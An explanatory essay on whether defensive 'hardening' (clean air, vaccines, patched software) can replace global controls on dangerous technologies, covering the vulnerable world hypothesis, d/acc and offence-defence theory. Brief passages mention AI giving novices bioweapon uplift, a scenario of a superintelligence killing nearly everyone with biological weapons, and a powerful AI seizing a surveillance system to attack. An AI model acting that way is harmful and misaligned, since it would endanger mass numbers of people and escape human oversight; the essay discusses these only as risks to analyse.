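# Can defence keep pace with attack? Hardening society against future weapons, and its limits

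## What does it mean to harden a society, and why might it not be enough?

A society that fears a dangerous technology can try to keep it away from people who would misuse it. It can also protect whatever those people would attack, so that the technology does little harm even if they get it. Most countries do some of each. The open question is how much protection alone could achieve if attempts to restrict the technology failed or nobody made them.

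Suppose a small group with some training in biology deliberately starts a pandemic by making a dangerous virus and releasing it in a large city. One way to prevent this is to control the equipment. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people could no longer buy their own synthesis machines. The United States has a much milder rule. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers with robust screening.

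The other way is to let the attack come and make it fail. *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, illustrates this with a short story set in 2042. A new virus appears in a world where most people already rely on filtered and well-ventilated air. A day after scientists identify its sequence, pocket air testers can detect it. About 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice to put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. That is enough to push the number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak is over within two months. None of this requires knowing where the virus came from.

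Hardening, the general name for Buterin's approach, means lowering the harm an attack can do by protecting its targets, whoever the attacker is. Examples include filtered air, secure software, shelters, missile interceptors and spare parts for the power grid. Resilience, the ability to keep working or recover after an attack has succeeded, is one part of hardening. Policy documents often use "resilience" more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists resisting a harm alongside absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting to it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* defines resilience as coping and recovery but gives DNA screening as an example. That is a bit odd, because screening protects nobody once a virus has been released. It is a control, since it works by keeping materials from people.

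Global controls are worldwide limits on who may develop, hold or use a dangerous technology, along with the monitoring and enforcement those limits need. Nonproliferation is a global control that keeps a capability among the few who already have it, as nuclear weapons treaties try to do. Global controls work only if nearly every country that matters agrees to them and someone monitors compliance. Hardening doesn't need such agreement. A city can filter its air whatever its neighbours do, and the filters work equally well whether a pathogen comes from a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an infected animal.

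### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The underlying worry is that some future invention might be both devastating and easy to use. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

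The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu.

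The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop almost every small group that tries to do something nearly everyone abhors. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary enormously, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

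Such people do exist. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and tried to make biological weapons, but according to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, it failed because its members did not understand the organisms they were working with. The nerve gas they released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 was too weak to kill on a massive scale. The fear in that essay is that AI will supply the missing expertise, and that AI capable of doing so will keep getting cheaper. There is some support for this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, record that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would give such help.

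Bostrom's main example is an alternative history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough instead. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have discovered the same method. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have banned glass and seized batteries, but pieces of glass would have remained scattered everywhere. Hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, without needing to coordinate. The story includes no attempt to protect the cities, presumably because little could protect a city from a nuclear bomb already inside it.

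Bostrom calls "easy nukes" a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a whole year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. But if the same five people could spend that year producing a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, which Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", he expects that civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single group would have to succeed only once.

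The attackers and their effort are the same in both cases, and only the harm from one successful attack differs. Hardening reduces that harm. If clean air and quick vaccines could limit deaths to some thousands in a release that would otherwise have killed billions, bio-doom would become more like the moderately easy bomb, which is terrible but survivable.

The reduction would have to be large, though. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that one attacker could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, which is a range of about four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only where a factor of two is decisive, and a factor of two is about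 0.3 of a power of ten, or some 8 per cent of the range. Bostrom does not apply this to protection, but by the same arithmetic, halving the deaths from each attack is worth no more than halving the number of attackers. A hundredfold cut in deaths would cover about half the range. Cuts on that scale are at least conceivable for infectious disease, because an outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

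Powerful actors pose a different problem. In a Type-2a vulnerability, states or other strong actors are able to cause devastation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Imagine that nuclear submarines were easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. Whichever superpower struck first could then destroy the other's arsenal and come through relatively unscathed, and mutual fear might drive both towards striking. Nobody in this story needs unusual motives. Hardening works here by changing incentives, and it can change them for better or worse. A submarine that the enemy cannot find makes a first strike much less attractive. Hardened missile silos can do the same for their owner, but a side with enough of them also has an arsenal big enough to threaten a first strike of its own. (Bostrom has further types for accidents and for slow damage that millions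 of people do together, as with global warming. Neither involves an attacker.)

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, the only general remedy he sees is far stronger policing within states and far stronger global governance. He also leaves open whether the benefits of that remedy would outweigh its harms.

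### Getting the protection first

Bostrom writes that a vulnerability can close, and that the danger in "easy nukes" would end if it became reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. That would be hardening, but his paper gives it surprisingly little room. The specific countermeasures he lists include blocking dangerous information, restricting materials, deterring attackers, using surveillance and taking more care, none of which protects a target.

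Bostrom discusses protection mainly as part of differential technological development, a principle he first proposed in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. The principle can work without permanently stopping any invention, because the order in which technologies arrive matters even if every possible one will arrive eventually. A broad vaccine, for example, is far more useful if it exists before an engineered plague than if it follows one. Bostrom points out that even a one-month delay could be important if a technology carries a significant risk every month until defences are in place. The protective work he would promote includes disease monitoring, public health capacity and better air filters.

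The principle requires some foresight, but in the original urn metaphor the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore changes the metaphor so that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and many people reach in at once. He admits that the principle is difficult to apply correctly.

Bostrom also says that differential technological development does not by itself solve vulnerabilities that persist for a long time. He means cases where adequate protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage even at "technological maturity". He defines that phrase in note 35 as having capabilities close to the maximum economic productivity and control over nature that could feasibly be achieved. He does not argue in the note that destruction would keep the advantage at that point, and elsewhere he says only that protection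 against nuclear weapons may turn out to be impossible.

If protection is merely harder to develop than destruction, a long enough head start could still be sufficient. But no head start is long enough if destruction keeps its advantage even after people have invented nearly everything there is to invent.

### Armour for the sheep

Buterin builds a political programme on the protective half of Bostrom's principle. He calls it d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks defence and decentralisation belong together because free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a period of war that ends in rule by the strongest.

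In *d/acc*, Buterin explains the programme by removing one part at a time. Without the emphasis on defence, everyone gets more powerful tools, and the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe or of someone taking permanent control by posing as its protector. Without decentralisation, safety depends on a central authority that is often a source of danger itself. Without acceleration, society gives up large benefits for restraint that does not last, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. Buterin grants that such restraint can work for a while, and counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far.

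He drew the same contrast a few months later in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field) kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) calls for defences that "armor the sheep" over ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves means finding and stopping every possible attacker, and in discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis this often requires one dominant power that watches everybody. Buterin argues that this can't work in a world without a dominant power. He adds that a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system and use it to attack, which is harder to do with armour.

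He wants armour to make up a "larger share" of defence, but he does not claim that it is enough. He still favours slowing down superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware. He also thinks that partial protection can be useful, because an attacker who already has a strong position may hold back if the attack has a high chance of at least partly failing.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* briefly makes the same case before criticising it. Regulating the safety features of benchtop DNA synthesisers is hard, but if everyone can easily get vaccines and treatments, starting a successful pandemic becomes much harder, and some attackers may not try. This could deter even some of the apocalyptic residual, since a person who is willing to die for an attack may still not bother with one that will fail. The criticism is mostly about states: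 defences can unsettle relations between rivals, so innovation is no substitute for statecraft. This problem applies much more to Type-2a vulnerabilities than to lone attackers.

### The argument in premises

A strong form of the case, stronger than Buterin's own, would dispense with global controls altogether. It needs something like these premises:

1. Dangerous technologies will sooner or later reach people who would use them, and nobody can count on controls to prevent it.
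2. It is possible to protect people, and the systems they depend on, well enough that an attack falls short of catastrophe.
3. The protection can be in place before the weapon is.
4. The protection can cover every avenue of attack that could lead to catastrophe, including avenues nobody has thought of yet.
5. Defenders can afford to keep the protection up as attackers add to their efforts.

If all five hold, society can survive the spread of dangerous technologies without policing who has them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests a more modest conclusion, that a decisive shift towards defence in key domains may reduce the reliance on difficult global coordination, such as pauses in AI development. That conclusion can hold even if protection works in only some domains, since controls can deal with the others.

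Not everyone accepts premise 1. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay that rejects d/acc, proposes that the United States and China monopolise the most dangerous AI before it gets cheap. But the main objections to hardening concern the other four premises.

The fragility of people and infrastructure is a problem for Premise 2. Engineers cannot redesign a human body as they can a bunker, and most power grids, hospitals and food supplies developed in peacetime with cost in mind. Buterin, however, expects some easy gains from adapting bodies and buildings to crowded indoor life, because humans evolved when there were about eight million of them, living mostly outdoors.

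The trouble with premise 3 is build-out time, the time between deciding on a defence and having it in place where it is needed. Even software, which costs almost nothing to copy, has this problem. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, points out on its page *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that after someone finds a flaw, developers have to fix it and publish the update, and then every user has to install it, which can take months. Attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Buterin says the most compelling objection he received was a version of this one, that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there is no time to build all the good things first.

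The objection to premise 4 is that a defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. The essay against d/acc supposes, for the sake of argument, that wastewater monitoring, DNA screening and customer identity checks have basically solved engineered pandemics. Even then, an attacker could use insect-sized drones or mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. The essay argues that a single cheap technology with the power to end civilisation is enough to make the whole strategy fail.

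The objection to premise 5 is about cost. The same essay argues that launching two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several. It claims that spending on defence has to grow exponentially as threats and actors multiply, while spending on attack grows only linearly, but it doesn't derive these rates. Its other example is nuclear missile defence. An attacker who faces an expensive shield can build more missiles, which the defender must then pay to intercept. Or the attacker can send the bomb by ship to a dock next to Washington, hidden in a container, and missile interceptors can't stop it.

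## What does it mean for attack or defence to have the advantage?

The objection about missile shields depends on whether one more missile costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it. Scholars of international relations have argued about comparisons like this for nearly fifty years, mostly with armies and territory in mind, under the name offence-defence theory. The theory provides the definition that premise 5 needs and some reasons to distrust sweeping claims that attack or defence "has the advantage".

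### A ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory systematically in 1978. He was writing about the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everyone can end up worse off even if nobody wanted a war. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence, and that when defence is easier, a state can make itself safe without frightening its neighbours very much.

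Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find two meanings of "easier" in Jervis's article. One is how much an investment in attack achieves against an investment in defence. The other is how much a side gains by moving first. Bostrom's "safe first strike" is dangerous mainly because of the gain from moving first. Like most writers since Jervis, Garfinkel and Dafoe treat that gain separately and use "offence-defence balance" only for the comparison of investments.

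In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker would have to spend $3 million to win. The ratio is 3:1, and a larger first number is better for the defence. (Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's spending on top instead, so in their paper a larger number means an easier attack.)

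The same ratio can be used for aims other than conquest. In general, the offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to achieve a given aim, compared with how much the defender must spend to prevent it. The ratio is meaningful only for a specified aim, attacker and defender. For example, the ratio for blacking out one town for an evening may be very different from the ratio for keeping a whole country dark for a month, even if the saboteurs and the power grid are the same.

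The outcome depends on each side's budget as well as the cost ratio. At 3:1, which favours the defender, an attacker with ten times the defender's budget still wins. At 1:100, which favours the attacker, a cult that spends $5 million forces its target to spend $500 million, which a rich country can afford.

A related measure, the cost-exchange ratio, compares the cost of adding one more unit of attack with the cost of the defence that cancels it. This ratio can differ a lot from the overall balance. A defender might pay heavily for a radar network and then fairly little for each interceptor, so the overall balance looks poor while the cost-exchange ratio looks fine. In an arms race like the one between missiles and interceptors, the cost of the next unit determines which side can keep going.

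### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defence can easily change as both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. If $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million may not offset $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk round it, while a wall along the whole border may be very hard to get past. Doubling the spending can therefore much more than double the protection. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

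Economists model competition and conflict with a contest success function, which can also describe the balance between attack and defence. The function F(A, D) gives the success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. Success can be whatever matters in the case at hand, such as territory taken, and investment can be money or a measure of capability such as troop numbers. One can fix a level of success and ask what ratio of investments the attacker needs to reach it, or fix the ratio and ask how much success the attacker can expect. Either way, the answer may change as both sides invest more.

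In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

Their main invasion example has a front with ten places where the attacker might break through. At most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each place, because extra soldiers get in each other's way and make a better target for artillery. Defenders fight from cover, so each defending unit cancels two attacking units. (A common military rule of thumb is three to one.) The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops, sending a full unit to as many places as it can.

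With one unit on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each place. The attacker sends everything to one place, loses 0.2 of a unit and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker strikes two places, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through. With three units each, the total is still 1.2, because the attacker strikes three places but loses 0.6 at each. With four, it falls to 0.8. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at each place, which cancels a full attacking unit.

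At that level, even a much richer attacker can't break through. It could bring ten units and fill every place on the front, and the defender's five would still stop them. Surprise helps when troops are sparse, because the attacker can concentrate where the defender is weak. Once the defender is fairly strong everywhere, the attacker would need more troops in one place than can fit there.

The model is very simple, with no reinforcements and a front that is equally easy to defend everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax these assumptions in an appendix and find the same basic mechanism. An older model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also has the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the mechanism with the Normandy landings of 1944. A long Allied deception campaign made Germany spread its troops over many plausible landing sites, so the Allies had the numbers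 they needed on the beaches they chose. If both sides had had far larger forces, Germany might have held every plausible site comfortably, while the Allies might have struggled to land more troops on Sword Beach, which was already congested. Nobody can test this, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does little to confirm it.

### Flaws that only the attacker knows

The software model concerns zero days, which are flaws that attackers can use because the developers and users don't know about them. In the model, attackers and defenders both search for flaws, and a flaw the attacker has found is a weapon unless the defender has found it too.

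Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10 of them. On average, the defender also finds one of the attacker's 10, which leaves nine known only to the attacker. If each side finds 50, that number rises to 25, and if each finds 90, it falls back to nine. In general, when each side finds a share p of the flaws, the share known only to the attacker is p(1 − p), which is the share the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender misses. It peaks at 25 per cent when each side finds half.

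The middle column of the table shows this result. The last column changes one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions, so that the defender manages to repair only half of what it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% |
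| 99% | about 1% | about 50% |

If half the repairs are missing, better search tools on both sides never start to favour the defender. They keep helping the attacker until both sides have found every flaw, and even then half the flaws are still usable. The encouraging part of the result therefore depends on protection reaching the targets. A defender's knowledge of a flaw does little for a hospital that hasn't installed the update.

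It also depends on both sides improving equally. If both go from finding 10 per cent of the flaws to finding 50 per cent, the share the attacker can use rises from 9 to 25 per cent. If only the attacker improves, that share rises to 45 per cent.

Missing even a tiny percentage of flaws may be too much. When each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the defender has missed just one, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker has found it. Some attacks need more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero days in Windows. But if one flaw is enough for a catastrophe, the model is reassuring only when the defender comes extremely close to finding them all.

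Some of the model's simplifications make things look worse for the defender than they are. It treats the two sides' discoveries as independent, but if both use similar automated tools they may tend to find the same flaws, and more overlap leaves the attacker with fewer secrets. Others make things look better, since the model has no new flaws arriving while the search goes on. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-run effect of automated search is ambiguous. In the long run, they think, the picture would decisively favour defence if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear. (Real data on software flaws come later.)

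### Where the pattern fails

Both models have a limited number of points to defend and a defender who can make each of them safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough for OD-scaling. First, full coverage of a point must leave the attacker almost no success there. Second, the defender must be able to reach full coverage everywhere. Third, at some lower level of investment, the gaps must let the attacker do real harm. Fourth, the overall attack must succeed if it succeeds at even one point, and fail otherwise.

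Missile defence probably breaks the condition about covering everything. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting. On average, one missile in ten gets through, so a hundred missiles produce ten hits. Two interceptors per missile would let through only one in a hundred, but for any fixed number per missile, the hits on the ship grow in proportion to the number of missiles. To avoid this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, and they would get in each other's way. Growth on both sides therefore seems to favour attack, however large the forces become. Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about defensive drones, which could hover around a target, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. They call OD-scaling there plausible but far from certain.

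For pathogens they leave the question to future work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper on how AI capabilities spread, gives one reason for pessimism: even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If no cure exists, a better search for cures doesn't protect anyone from the agent. That would be a serious problem for a defence based on medicines, but much less of one for air filters, which work without a cure.

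### One balance or many?

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a 2026 post on the blog The Course Correct, objects that no single balance exists. In its example, the balance changes with the target and the amount of territory sought, even though the attacker and its weapons stay the same. Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, and attacking would cost it three times what defending would cost Nationplace, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the small population would have to spread out to defend it, and the ratio might be 1:1. If Countryland instead attacked Stateground, which has exposed coasts, the ratio might be 1:2.

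If Nationplace attacks Countryland instead, the ratio is 1:6, because Countryland is easy to invade and Nationplace has built its forces for attack. To describe the conflict as a whole, the essay uses Glaser and Kaufmann's compound balance, which multiplies the two ratios. Here, 3:1 times 1:6 gives 1:2. Because the result is below one, the essay argues, the situation pushes both countries towards attacking, even though an attack on Nationplace looks hard on its own.

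Multiplying the ratios makes sense because it compares what the two countries would pay to attack with what they would pay to defend. But the conclusion about both countries is too strong. Suppose that attacking costs Countryland 3 and defending costs it 12, while attacking costs Nationplace 2 and defending costs it 1. The two ratios are still 3:1 and 1:6, and the compound is still 1:2. Attack is much cheaper than defence for Countryland, but twice as expensive for Nationplace. A compound below one guarantees only that attack is cheaper than defence for at least one side, though that may be enough to start a war.

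In one of the essay's cases, Countryland spends billions on impenetrable fortifications along its borders with both neighbours. The ratio for an attack by Nationplace improves from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance between the two countries rises to 3:1, and both now have reason to stay on the defensive. But the other neighbour, Stateground, has a secret stockpile of highly transmissible biological weapons. It had never used them because it feared the disease would spread back to its own people, and it could not afford to protect them. The fortifications would now keep the disease inside Countryland, which makes the weapons much safer for Stateground to use.

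The essay supposes that the balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50. A geometric mean with the improved 3:1 gives roughly 1:4 for the whole system, which favours attack even though Countryland built only defences. The essay admits that nobody knows how to average such numbers. The 1:50 is also invented, and the wall would have to stop nearly all movement of people, which real borders rarely do. But the same mechanism can work without a wall, since a state that secretly vaccinated its own population against a virus would have less to fear from releasing it.

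This is a reason to ask whom a defence protects, and from what. It is only a weak reason to oppose filters and vaccines that everybody has, because those also protect the people Stateground would attack. In the essay, Countryland could have spent the money on protection against disease, or allied with Stateground.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reaches a similar view in computer security. Writers in that field use "balance" to mean the amount of damage, spending, the difficulty of an attack or the temptation to launch one, and these need not change together. The paper calls it "probably not so useful" to ask which side the balance favours overall, since the goal is to push it towards defence in any case. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing what to build next, but someone deciding whether defence can replace controls needs to know how far the balance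 can be pushed.

### What the critics leave standing

*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reviews other objections to the theory from scholars of war. Early critics, including Jack Levy and John Mearsheimer, argued that the offensive and defensive qualities of weapons are hard to measure and impossible to tell apart. The usual rule was that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Keir Lieber replied that defenders also need mobility, to rush troops to a threatened point, and attackers also need firepower, to break through. Even a fortress can help an attacker by freeing soldiers to attack somewhere else.

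Lieber also examined decisions for war by Prussia in the 1860s, and by Germany in 1914 and 1939. He found that leaders attacked to improve their country's position and used whatever technology they had. Others, such as Richard Betts, go further and treat technology as roughly neutral, because a state that wants a war badly enough will usually find a way to fight it. The statistical evidence doesn't settle the matter. The political scientist James Fearon noted in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), first circulated in the 1990s, that tests of whether offensive advantage causes war lagged behind the theory.

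Shiping Tang separates the real balance between attack and defence from the balance that leaders perceive, and only perceptions can affect a decision to attack. In August 1914 Germany and France launched large offensives within days of each other, each convinced that attack had the advantage, but machine guns and barbed wire led to years of stalemate. A strong defence that the enemy underestimates may still defeat an attack, but it won't deter one, so secret or poorly understood hardening loses part of its value.

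Blagden denies that the balance between attack and defence causes wars by itself. He also denies that a state can prove its peaceful intentions by buying defensive weapons, since an aggressor could buy the same ones as a disguise. In his view, the motive for war comes from politics, but for any given motive, the difficulty of attacking clearly affects whether a state attacks. That difficulty depends on geography and human skill as well as technology. In 1940 the German army took France across land borders with relative ease, but it couldn't do the same to Britain across the English Channel.

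This modest version is enough for judging hardening. The people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" already want to attack, so what matters is how hard a particular attack is for a particular group, at the scale on which both sides now work. That question is still sound after all these criticisms, but they do rule out labelling a whole technology "defensive" and expecting more of it to bring peace.

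### Can an easier attack leave states better off?

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues from a model that states' welfare falls as attack gets easier, reaches a low point in the middle, and then partly recovers. Most of the theory assumes instead that the easier attack becomes, the worse off states are.

In the model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. When defence is very strong, a little spending is enough to deter an attack. As attack gets easier, each state has to spend more to keep the peace. If attack becomes easy enough, deterrence fails and war is the only stable outcome.

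From around that point, a further shift towards attack starts to help. Extra weapons make the most difference when neither attack nor defence is favoured, so that is when states spend the most on war. When striking first decides nearly everything, a bigger army adds little, so states spend less. Wars also end sooner. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of military operations, each of which may end in stalemate and lead to another. With an even balance, the chance of stalemate is one half, so a war takes two operations on average. That average falls to 1.1 if attack has a ten-to-one advantage and rises to 11 if defence does. After a decisive war, the winner rules everything and no longer needs weapons against its rival.

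Bressler and colleagues' historical cases include China's Warring States period (475 to 221 BC). Fortresses were nearly impregnable at its start, but siege engines improved, and the state of Qin conquered its rivals in only nine years. Bressler and colleagues still rank strong defence as the best outcome, and they warn that leaders have often overrated attack. Germany expected a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941, as did Iraq over Iran in 1980.

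The U-shape holds only if the winner of a war comes out ahead. If it applied to every weapon, partial protection could be worse than none, because it could move the world from quick wars with small losses into the middle of the U, where losses are larger. Bressler and colleagues define a "Pyrrhic victory condition", under which the losses from war are so great that a state prefers peace even to an attack that is certain to succeed. In their basic model, this happens when those losses exceed everything victory brings: the rival's half of whatever they were disputing, its territory, and the savings from no longer having to arm. Once the condition holds, a state never gains by attacking, however strong attack may be, and the recovery on the far side of the U disappears.

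A weapon that can end civilisation easily meets this condition for any state that would suffer along with its victims. In the model, such states stay at peace, and Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may already have this effect for much of the world. They also list things the model leaves out, including accidental war, harm to countries that took no part, and the dangerous period when a state has nuclear weapons but could not yet strike back after an attack. These omissions might be tolerable for ordinary weapons, but one accident with a weapon that can kill billions could outweigh everything the model includes.

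The model also leaves out the apocalyptic residual. Its attackers want territory, care about their losses and stop fighting once they have won. Someone who releases a pathogen to kill as many people as possible isn't trying to win a war, and their success wouldn't lead to a peaceful empire. Against such people, easier attack means more deaths, and partial protection can't backfire by turning a quick war with few losses into a longer, more destructive one.

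Protection can still do harm between states. Bressler and colleagues note that effective missile defences would weaken the Pyrrhic victory condition by limiting the damage nuclear weapons can do. A state that expects to survive retaliation has less reason to stay at peace.

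## Has defence kept pace with attack in the past?

If new weapons regularly outran defences, the damage should be visible in history. Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) finds no such pattern. Its main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate rose and fell sharply but shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes.

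Tabarrok makes a similar case for computing, which has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Criminals now carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced by then, yet viruses and ransomware have not come to endanger a large part of the internet's economy. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online. Maintaining that stability still took an almost fivefold rise in spending. He adds that reading a human genome has become a million times cheaper with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. The genome comparison is weak, because a bioweapon maker has to produce and grow an organism as well as read its DNA.

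Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance carries the burden of proof. His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that attackers are also defenders. An invading country has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier both helps and hurts everyone, so it may not change the balance of power much.

### What do war deaths measure?

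The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance. He argues that deaths in war do not measure the balance, which is about what a particular attacker and defender can do to each other. Strong defence can raise the death toll by prolonging a war, and the First World War, with its trenches, is one of the peaks on the graph.

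Deaths also depend on whether countries stand to gain from war. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2023), a post on a military history blog, argues that the industrial revolution made building factories more sensible than seizing a neighbour's resources, and that nuclear weapons then made total war ruinous. The death rate could therefore stay flat or fall while weapons became far more dangerous.

O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States hold about 30 per cent of the world's land, and he is 99 per cent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago held much less than 1 per cent. By this measure attackers have done well, though states also grew because people found better ways to govern large areas.

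Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, lists familiar cases in which technology did shift the balance. Castles, for example, favoured defenders until cannon could break them, and tanks favoured attackers. Stewart accepts that such shifts may not determine how many people die in war, which is about as much as the graph can support.

Even as a record of deaths, the graph can mislead, because its logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the death rate by ten, makes large rises look small. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives figures from a version of the same graph. The rate was about 2 deaths per 100,000 people in both 1400 and 2000, but about 150 in the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second. In a world of eight billion people, 2 per 100,000 is 160,000 deaths a year and 200 per 100,000 is 16 million.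 The death rate can keep returning to the same level even after catastrophes of that size.

O'Keefe also sees a trend in the peaks. The graph shows no conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several since. One reader replied that wars in the 1600s were just as destructive for the countries involved. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

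The early data may also be too poor to settle this. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) uses a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke, which it describes as incomplete, particularly for the distant past and outside Europe. Where Brecke found no estimate of deaths, the series assumes 32, his minimum for including a conflict. Early periods may therefore look calmer than they were.

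A longer record supports Tabarrok on the trend but probably understates the average death toll of war. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found no trend in how often large wars occurred over the last 500 years, and the wars look much like chance events arriving at a steady average rate. But a few enormous wars account for so much of the killing that the average of past wars is a bad guide to what to expect, because a record of any ordinary length will probably contain too few of them. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average toll is at least 1.5 times the observed one, and Taleb put it at about three times in a later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

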